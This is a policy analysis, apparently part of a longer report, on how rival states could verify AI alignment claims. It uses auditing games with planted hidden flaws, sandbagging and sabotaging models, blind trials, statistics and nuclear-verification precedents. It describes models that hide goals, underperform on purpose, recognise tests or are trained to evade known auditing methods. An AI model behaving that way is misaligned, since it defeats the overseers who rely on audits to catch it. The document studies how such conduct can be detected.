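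The auditor's success depended heavily on the training recipe used to plant the flaws. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 flaws. Tools that helped with the easy models often made the auditor worse on the hard ones. A state could therefore make its method look more than twice as good by choosing how to plant the flaws.

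The best tools needed no access to the models' internals, which would suit a state that wants to keep its weights private. But the result may be due more to this auditor than to the tools, because the auditor often failed to draw the right conclusion from internal evidence that pointed to the flaw.

All 56 models were flawed, so the figures don't measure false alarms. An auditor allowed ten guesses could probably find something to report in a clean model too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which Britain's AISI included clean models. Two of the five models sandbagged, and the other three had only harmless oddities, such as switching languages. The searchers had up to 160 person-hours. They flagged all three clean models and missed one of the two that sandbagged, so they were right about one model in five. Tossing a coin would get 2.5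 right on average.

Anthropic had much better results in January 2026 with models that sabotaged its work openly. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a researcher working with an AI auditor correctly told three saboteurs from two clean models within two hours. The auditor's summary and scores exposed only one saboteur, because averaging hid the incriminating transcripts of the other two. The researcher found those two by reading the most suspicious of about 2,100 transcripts.

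| Game | Models | Flaws found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 1 flawed | By 3 of 4 human teams | None included |
| Anthropic's AI auditors | The same model | In 13% of single runs, 42% of combined runs | None included |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 2 flawed, 3 clean | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 flawed, 2 clean | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
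| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 flawed | In 35.5% of runs by chat, 58.0% with the best tool | None included |

None of these results would meet the invented limits of 80% and 5%. Even the perfect score in Anthropic's game comes from so few models that the false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 78%.

### A blind trial between two states

A and B could run a larger game in which each tries to find the other's flaws. The numbers are again invented.

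1. The states choose a reference model, check that they hold the same file, and agree what counts as a flaw.
2. Each state makes 40 copies. It plants a flaw in 20 of them and gives the other 20 a similar amount of harmless training.
3. For each flawed copy, the state records a test that reliably brings the flaw out.
4. Each state publishes a commitment to its answers, including those tests.
5. The states exchange the copies under random labels.
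6. Each state runs its method on the other's copies, within agreed limits on time and computing. For every copy, the method must return a verdict and, if it says "flawed", name the flaw.
7. The states commit to their verdicts, reveal everything and compare.

The clean copies need the harmless training because both states have the original model. If the clean copies were identical to it, B could find every flawed copy just by comparing files.

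The recorded tests prevent A from planting nothing and then claiming that B's method missed something. Similarly, in AISI's game, a model counted as a sandbagger only if a password raised its score on some task by at least ten percentage points, which showed that it had the ability it was hiding.

A could still make B's method fail by planting flaws that nobody could find, and it would have a motive to do so if a longer pause helped it catch up. If both states wanted to resume, each could instead plant easy flaws so that the other's method passed, and other countries would bear the risk of a worthless milestone. A panel from those countries could plant a third set of flaws for both methods to find. If B's method found 17 of the panel's 20 flaws but only 5 of A's, the states would have good reason to examine how A had planted its flaws.

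The panel should also use some types of flaw that neither state has practised on, because a method tuned to known flaws may miss others. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, used 6 of their 14 behaviours while developing their tools.

A trial of this kind would use little computing power, because changing an existing model takes far less than training a new one. It should therefore easily stay below a limit on the scale of AI training during a pause. But a pause could also restrict dangerous AI research, and the agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose would restrict both. The states would then have to agree that planting flaws in models is permitted research.

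### Seventeen out of twenty

Suppose B's method finds 17 of A's 20 flaws, or 85%. That is above the 80% limit, but 20 copies are a small sample. One standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the share found (0.85), n is the number of flawed copies (20), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is an interval from about 64% to 95%, so the method's true detection rate could be well below the limit. (A more cautious formula, the one behind the earlier example of ten planted faults, gives 62% to 97%.)

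The agreement has to state whether the score itself or the bottom of the interval must reach 80%. If the bottom must, a method tested on 20 flawed copies passes only with a perfect score. Finding 170 of 200 flaws would narrow the interval to between 79% and 89%, but the method would still just miss.

If A plants the same four flaws five times each, the real uncertainty is much larger than it would be with twenty independent flaws. Uncertainty is also larger if B reruns the same few test scenarios.

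The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a method that flagged every copy would find all 20 flaws. Suppose B's method also flags 2 of the 20 clean copies. Its false-alarm rate is then 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 30%. B would need to test about 60 clean copies with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 5%, according to the rule of three.

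False alarms would also affect how states used the method afterwards. If it wrongly flagged 10% of clean models, a state that checked ten clean models would have a 65% chance of at least one false alarm. Its developers might soon start ignoring the warnings.

Some apparent false alarms may be real flaws that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that they did not remove the odd behaviours their base model already had. Counting such a discovery as an error would penalize the best methods, so the states should try to reproduce it and, if they can, leave that copy out of the score.

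### From the reference model to the frontier

Passing the trial shows that a method works on copies of the reference model, but the states need it to work on B-7 and on the stronger models B will train after the pause.

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, that researchers had given specific flaws or quirks. By comparing each model's activations with those of the original, an AI investigator could usually work out what the extra training had been about. Ordinary training covers many subjects at once and would leave much weaker traces. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated material as possible when planting a flaw, which A and B could do. But nobody has a version of B-7 known to be free of the flaw, so investigators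 couldn't make the same comparison there.

Frontier models are also more capable than openly released ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This amounted to 8 points on Epoch's index of overall capability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

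The gap is larger than four months for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyberattack skills, which matter a great deal for alignment. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's four-month figure, the true gap is closer to eight months. Epoch can also compare only the models it knows about, and B's best model may be secret.

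Most of the published games used older models than they needed to. Sheshadri and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, as did AISI, and that model is much further from the frontier than today's best open models. Anthropic's saboteur models were versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much closer to the frontier.

The states could look for a trend by repeating the trial on models of increasing size. Suppose a method finds 19 of 20 flaws in a model with 7 billion weights, 18 in one with 70 billion and 17 in one with 700 billion. If that trend continues, it will find 16 in a model with 7 trillion.

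But the fall from 19 to 17 could easily be chance. With 20 flawed copies at each size, the true change could be anywhere from an 8-point improvement to a 28-point decline. By the formula used earlier to compare old and new questions, the states would need about 110 flawed copies at each size to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point decline. Even a clear trend might not last, because a method could work well at every size the states tried and then fail on the first model able to detect the audit and mislead the auditors.

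Size is also a poor measure of ability. Qwen 3.5 Plus, with 397 billion weights, scores 146.1 points in Epoch's table, while Qwen 3.5 Flash, with 35 billion, scores 144.9. The states should therefore order the series by measured ability. They should also vary how they plant the flaws, since the training recipe alone changed the auditor's average success rate by 29 percentage points.

Even if the method works on frontier models, B might never run it on B-7, or might run it and ignore the result. A could ask to see the method run on B-7 inside an enclave. This would be simpler than a double-blind evaluation, because the method is public and A has no questions to protect. But B could train B-7 against a public method, just as it could against a probe it knew about. To make this harder, the states could approve several methods and draw one at random after B has frozen the model.

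### The Joint Verification Experiment

American and Soviet scientists faced a similar transfer problem when they tried to measure each other's nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but the two countries had still not ratified it by 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reports that successive American presidents maintained that remote instruments could not show for certain whether a Soviet test exceeded the limit. The strength of the tremor recorded by a distant seismometer depends on the surrounding rock as well as on the bomb. A formula that works for explosions in Nevada can give the wrong answer for explosions in Kazakhstan, much as a detection rate measured on Llama may be wrong for B-7.

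In December 1987 the two governments agreed to let each side measure explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), this Joint Verification Experiment was meant to help them agree on verification so that they could ratify the 1974 treaty and a related one from 1976. Each side could use the technique it had proposed. The American technique, CORRTEX, measured the power of an explosion by how fast its shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb.

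The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Scientists from both countries attended each test. A photograph in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* shows American airmen securing 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of CORRTEX gear for the flight to Semipalatinsk.

The experiment was part of wider negotiations that lasted from 1982 to 1990. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) says these negotiations produced new verification procedures and changed attitudes about whether the Soviet Union was complying.

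A and B could copy the idea by allowing deeper access once, to find out how far they can rely on the reference models. B would take a frontier model it had already replaced, plant flaws in some copies and load them into an enclave. A's experts would then run the shared method on them. If the method found 85% of the flaws in the reference model and 80% in B's old one, A would have some reason to trust it on B-7. If it found only 40% in the old model, A would know not to trust it on B-7. A would then have to offer one of its own old models for the same experiment.

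The comparison is limited because the scientists in 1988 were measuring the same physical quantity at both sites, whereas a planted flaw in an old model may have little in common with a natural flaw in a new one. The experiment also did not oblige both sides to accept one technique as the best. After the second explosion, a statement in the Reagan Library (1988) said that CORRTEX, the American government's "preferred method", had proved effective and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use. A and B should decide beforehand what result would make them adopt or reject a method.

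### What rivals could safely research together

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare four areas of research: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. For each, they consider whether cooperation could make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They judge that it is easier to cooperate on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against cooperating on the latter two.

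They favour verification because it mostly confirms claims that someone has already made, so it is unlikely to make a system more capable. The parties can also limit what it reveals. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, countries could photograph one another's territory from the air only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols, such as common rules for reporting incidents, record what both sides already know, and nobody needs access to a rival's system to draft them.

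Evaluations are riskier because they can involve privileged access to models and techniques for getting the best performance out of them, such as telling a model to think step by step. Infrastructure is also riskier because a rival could use shared computers or software for other purposes.

A method for finding hidden goals would count as an evaluation under Bucknall and colleagues' definitions, because it uncovers something new about a model. But much of the danger they describe comes from access to a rival's own systems, which a reference model avoids. The main remaining risk, which they raise about verification tools, is that a partner could secretly build in a "backdoor" and later use it to fake compliance. If B helped write the shared method, it might leave a blind spot and train B-7 to hide there. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders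 to find faults. The panel's unfamiliar flaws would be a further check.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. AI safety methods may be harder to separate from the systems they protect, but American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, including on AI safety.

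Governments have done much less. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. Shih and colleagues also discuss what it would take for both countries to trust jointly developed verification tools.

### Objections to a shared milestone

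Each state may wait for the other to do the work, since both benefit once a method passes. Suppose developing the method costs 10 and ending the pause is worth 8 to each state (invented values). Neither would pay for it alone, but each would gain 3 if they split the cost. If ending the pause is worth 15 to each, either state would gain 5 by paying alone but 15 if the other paid, so both might wait. The agreement could prevent this by fixing how many researchers, chips and planted flaws each state contributes. It would be harder to stop a state from sending mediocre researchers, especially if it wanted a longer pause.

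Large joint projects can also be slow even when everyone contributes. ITER, the international fusion project, is nine years behind schedule, according to Bucknall and colleagues. A similar delay to the shared method would extend the pause for every country.

A more serious objection is that the method might make models more powerful. In AISI's sandbagging game, training a model on a single correct answer restored the full hidden ability of every sandbagging model. Taylor and colleagues found it the most effective detection strategy the searchers tried, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. The states could measure this by testing the reference model's abilities before and after. If a method raised them by more than an agreed amount, the states could restrict its circulation.

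The planted flaws create another danger, because the recipes for them would help anyone who wanted to build a model that hides a secret loyalty from expert auditors. The states could show the recipes only to the panel. Other laboratories could still repeat the search on the same copies, but they could not make new ones, so the result would be less reproducible than promised in the milestone.

A and B would probably also argue about which reference model to use. In Epoch's table, the Chinese open model Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 and OpenAI's older open model gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8. The Chinese model is closer to the frontier, so it is better for the trial. But its developers know how they trained it, which would help a Chinese method, and American officials might suspect that it contained a hidden flaw. The states could use models from both countries and give more weight to each method's results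 on the other country's model. They would also have to replace the reference models as AI improved, so they should agree on a rule for choosing the next ones before anyone knows which models it will select.

### One result for everyone or one claim per country

| | Shared result on reference models | Claim about each country's model |
|---|---|---|
| What has to pass | A method | A named model |
| Secrets at risk | Few, apart from the recipes for hiding flaws | Weights, capabilities and test questions |
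| Who can check it | Any laboratory with the models | Testers whom both states accept |
| What could still go wrong | The method fails on frontier models, or a state doesn't use it | The model behaves well only in the test |
| How a state could cause delay | Contribute little, or plant impossible flaws | Fail on purpose, or reject a true claim |
| Who may resume | Everyone at once | One state or all, depending on the agreement |

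Rivals can verify a shared result more easily, but it is less direct evidence of whether their national models are aligned. Suppose the method passes every trial, and B then runs it on B-7 and finds a hidden goal. If the agreement required only a shared result, B has met its terms and may resume training, even though B now has evidence that its own model is misaligned.

The states could avoid this by also requiring each country to run the method on its own strongest model, and to stay paused if the method found a flaw that the country could not explain or fix. A would then need to inspect B's model again, but only to confirm that B ran a known procedure on the right file and reported the result truthfully. A would not have to invent a secret test and defend it against B's objections.

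## Weighing the evidence and deciding whether to accept a claim

Suppose B has allowed every test and inspection the agreement requires. B-7 passed the sealed test, A's inspectors found nothing wrong with B's safety process, and B's method for finding hidden flaws passed the blind trial on reference models. A still can't be certain, because all three results could have been the same if B's claim were false.

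A can combine the results with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. For each result, A estimates its probability if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false, then divides the first by the second. The values here are invented.

| Result | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test passed | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.375 |
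| Process inspection clean | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Blind trial of methods passed | 0.85 | 0.20 | 4.25 |

If A began by thinking the claim was as likely to be true as false, its starting odds were 1 to 1. Multiplying by the three ratios gives

1 × 2.375 × 1.5 × 4.25 ≈ 15.1.

Odds of 15.1 to 1 correspond to a probability of 15.1/16.1, or about 94%.

The clean inspection raises A's confidence the least, since a sound process can still produce an unsafe model. The blind trial raises it the most, but it tested B's method on other models with planted flaws. If the trial's results provide no evidence about B-7, its ratio is 1, and A's confidence falls to about 78%.

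The answer also depends on the starting odds, so two honest governments can disagree about the claim even when they agree about all the evidence. If A had given the claim a one-in-five chance at first, perhaps because B had so much to gain from resuming early, the same three results would raise it to 79%. A government that started at four in five would reach 98%.

The ratios are also hard to estimate. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) applies this kind of reasoning to arms-control inspections and notes that data for setting the probabilities are hard to find. For its model test, A could take 50 models with known flaws and count how many pass. If 20 do, the chance of a false pass is about 0.40, at least for flaws like those. A should also check how much its confidence would change if that estimate were wrong. If the chance of a false pass were 0.80, A's confidence would fall from 94%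 to 88%.

### When several results share one mistake

Harack and colleagues give an example in which a cheat has a 20% chance of getting past one safeguard and a 5% chance of getting past another. The chance of getting past both is 1%, but they stress that this holds only if the safeguards are independent. A makes a similar assumption when it multiplies, namely that if the claim is false, one misleading result doesn't make another more likely.

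Suppose A used a single AI system to read the test transcripts, B's records and the reports from the blind trial. If that system overlooks signs of trouble, all three results will look good. Say there is a 10% chance of this when the claim is false, and that each check on its own is still exactly as reliable as in the table. The chance that a false claim gets three good results is then

0.10 + 0.90 × (1/3 × 5/9 × 1/9) ≈ 0.119,

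where the three fractions keep the checks' overall false-pass chances at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.20. Without the shared cause it would be 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.20, or 0.048. A's confidence falls from 94% to 86%. If the shared cause has a 20% chance, it falls to 78%, the same as if A had ignored the blind trial.

If repetitions of a test share a weakness, there is a limit to how much they can raise confidence in a claim. Suppose that when the claim is false, there is a 30% chance that B-7 recognises every test and behaves well in it. If A starts out 50% confident in the claim, its confidence can never exceed 1/(1 + 0.3), or 77%, however many tests B-7 passes.

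Uncertainty about the test itself has a similar effect. *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* (2014) uses the example of a coin with an unknown bias. The bias is the same on every toss, so an observer can't treat it as a new unknown each time. If A's test lets through either 20% or 60% of unsafe models, and A thinks both equally likely, an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing twice (the average of 4% and 36%). Squaring the average rate of 40% would give only 16%.

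To find shared causes, A can list the people, software and assumptions behind each result and look for any that appear more than once.

| Possible fault | Affects the model test? | Affects the process inspection? | Affects the blind trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system reads everything and misses signs of trouble | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B-7 recognises tests | Yes | No | No |
| B's computers falsify their logs | If A relies on the logs | Yes | No |
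| The agreed definition of misbehaviour is too narrow | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| The maker of the enclave's chips helps B | Yes | No | If it runs in the enclave |

A can also measure the overlap between two tests. If the tests are independent and each misses 20 of the same 50 flawed models, about 8 models should be missed by both. If both miss the same 18, they probably share a weakness. Harack and colleagues suggest reducing such overlap in hardware by giving each monitoring device its own source of trust, so that a cheater has to defeat each device separately.

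A bad result can also change how much weight the good ones deserve. Suppose the inspectors find that B hid some of its test runs. Using the table, A would multiply its odds by 0.10/0.40 for the failed inspection and still be 72% confident. But if B hid runs, its pass on the model test may have been one lucky attempt among many. If A gives that test no weight, its confidence falls to about 52%.

### How sure A needs to be

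Let p be A's confidence in the claim, X the cost of accepting a false claim and Y the cost of rejecting a true one. Accepting costs (1 − p) × X on average and rejecting costs p × Y, so A should accept when

p ≥ X / (X + Y).

| Cost of accepting a false claim, compared with rejecting a true one | Confidence needed | Accept at 94%? | Accept at 78%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | Yes | Yes |
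| 3 times as high | 75% | Yes | Yes |
| 9 times as high | 90% | Yes | No |
| 19 times as high | 95% | No | No |

Accepting a false claim creates risks beyond the danger from B's next model. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) points out that a government that wrongly believes a threat has shrunk is unlikely to develop other ways of reducing it. For example, A might cut its own work on defences against misaligned models.

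Rejecting a true claim probably does less harm early in a pause than later, because extending the pause still reduces the risk substantially. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind it. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. A shared pause with continued safety research lowers it to 27% after 12 months, 7% after 24, 2.3% after 36 and 1.5% after 48. The second year lowers the risk by 20 percentage points and the fourth by less than one, so the country judging the claim should be more willing to accept it by the fourth year. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and they depend on the assumption that the first country to finish developing top-expert AI ends the danger from both. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79%.

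Governments will disagree about X and Y, and may present that disagreement as a dispute about evidence. The foreword to a book Allan Krass wrote at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, says that disputes about verification often conceal disputes about whether arms control is desirable at all. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) distinguishes monitoring, which gathers information, from verification, which is a judgement made at the political level. A's scientists can calculate the 94%, but its political leaders must decide whether 94% is enough. They should set that threshold before the tests, along with the pass mark.

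### Finding out in time

American policymakers accept that arms-control verification can't be perfect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has considered a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat.

Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, applied this standard to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, in an address reprinted in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles, but argued that it could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing, so the hidden missiles would not amount to a significant force.

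The standard worked less well later. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, and the United States learned of a problem with Russian compliance only after 2010, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) reports that the State Department found Russia in violation every year from 2014 to 2017. The United States withdrew in 2019. A five-year delay between finding a violation and withdrawing would be far too long for AI.

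If the lagging country secretly resumes training during a pause, the leader has to detect this and restart its own programme before the other catches up. Gan's model can be used to calculate how long the leader has. In the model, catching up takes 12 months if the lagging country resumes at the start of the pause. This is twice the original lag, because the lagging country learns less from the leader as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so catching up takes 8.6 months if training resumes after a year and 5.7 months if it resumes after two. Detecting a violation ten months after it began would be soon enough if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in. The same problem arises if one country accepts a false claim and stays paused while the other trains.

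A system that deters cheating can still fail the American standard. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection within the first 12-month window is enough to deter the lagging country, but if it cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. The two countries would need about six times as much monitoring to raise the chance of detection to 90%. The most monitoring that either would willingly pay for gives only a 49% chance of detection.

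These periods are all in months, but B could retrain B-7 in days. If A checked every 90 days, it would discover a change an average of 45 days after it was made, whereas the attack on Hugging Face took only three days.

Nitze's argument therefore covers only part of the problem. A has a chance of detecting a large training run, but an altered B-7 could run on a few machines unnoticed. Detecting such a change "in time" has to mean detecting it before B uses the new version, so B should announce each change in advance and wait for A to check it. Finke uses similar reasoning to recommend four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so this notice would let the members respond before an outsider could finish one.

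### What to do with an unclear result

Suppose A's confidence is 78% and it needs 90%. It should first ask whether its doubts matter. When Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START, the United States could no longer verify the exact number of Russian warheads. The State Department still judged that Russia was probably under the limit at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess was not militarily significant, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Similarly, A might not care whether B-7's attack rate is 0.10% or 0.12%, but it would care very much whether B-7 has a hidden goal. If its doubts do matter, A has four options.

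If B's model passed a second test that was as good as the first and fully independent of it, A's confidence would rise from 78% to 89%, just short of what it needs. If the two tests shared the 30% weakness described earlier, A's confidence would rise only to 81%. A should therefore change the test method and not just the questions. It also has to count any failure, or B could keep asking for retests until its model passed.

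A's main doubt is whether the blind trial's results apply to B-7, so it could ask to run the same method on B-7 inside an enclave. Dorn and Scott (2000) recommend giving every state the same routine inspections and reserving deeper ones for cases with credible evidence of a violation. An unclear result is weaker grounds than such evidence, so the agreement should specify which doubts justify which requests. For the most sensitive material, Harack and colleagues suggest letting human assessors examine it in a neutral data centre and report a single yes or no. The assessors might then have to accept limits on where they could work.

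A could accept the claim for a limited period, letting B resume for three months with a cap on its computing power. This would make a mistake less harmful, so A would need less confidence. If accepting a false claim would be three times as bad as rejecting a true one, instead of nine times, 78% confidence is enough. In Gan's model, a limit shorter than the catch-up time also protects A even if A detects nothing, because A restarts on a fixed date anyway. But B would keep whatever it had learned in those three months.

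Rival states could refer a dispute over a claim to a joint panel. American and Soviet negotiators set up commissions to discuss suspected violations, but each government still judged compliance for itself (UNIDIR, 2019). The State Department's report on New START had to explain what the United States had done about certain cases that remained ambiguous after discussion in the treaty's commission (State Department, 2025).

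A panel will probably work better on narrow questions, such as whether a particular run counts as an attack. Finke warns that governments might reject an expert council's overall verdict because they differ in how they weigh the risks or how cautious they are. The agreement also needs a rule for deadlock. While the panel argues, A gains by stalling if B must stay paused, and B gains by stalling if it may train. Limited acceptance with a low cap would reduce both states' incentive to stall.

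### When acceptance should lapse

A's evidence gets weaker with age. The State Department said in 2023 that its confidence in Russia's compliance would "diminish over time" if Russia kept blocking verification, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*. If there is a 1% chance each month that something A can't see makes B's claim false, A's confidence would start at 94% and drop below 90% in the fifth month, so A might accept the claim for four months at a time.

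Some events should end or suspend it sooner.

| Event | How A would learn of it | Effect on the acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| B retrains or replaces B-7 | B must publish a new commitment | It does not cover the new version until that version passes a test |
| B gives B-7 tools outside the agreed list | B's notice, or records of network traffic | It does not cover the new use |
| B-7 causes serious harm against its instructions | Victims, staff or public reports | It stops until a joint investigation finishes |
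| B refuses an agreed check | A's inspectors | It ends after a short deadline |
| Researchers break a method that A relied on | Published research | A recalculates without that result |

B claims only that attacks are rare, so a serious incident doesn't necessarily refute the claim. But if such an incident is 20 times as likely when the claim is false, it lowers A's confidence from 94% to 43%. That is reason enough to stop B's training while the two states investigate. B can save a copy of the half-trained model and resume training if the investigation clears the model, so the pause would delay B without forcing it to start over.

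A could misuse these rules by alleging an incident whenever B was about to catch up. The agreement should therefore define serious harm by events that both states can observe, such as an attack on a computer outside B's control. It should also specify whether B must stop training or may continue under a cap when acceptance expires, since neither state can count on informal restraint. RFE/RL's *New START* reports that after the treaty expired, a senior State Department official said there was no "gentlemen's agreement" to keep observing its limits.

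B should also keep an archived copy of B-7 for tests not yet invented. Harack and colleagues suggest something similar for training algorithms. A state that had cheated would expect to eventually fail a new test or have to refuse a reasonable one. If the archived B-7 failed, A would also have to reconsider any later models it had accepted based on the same methods.
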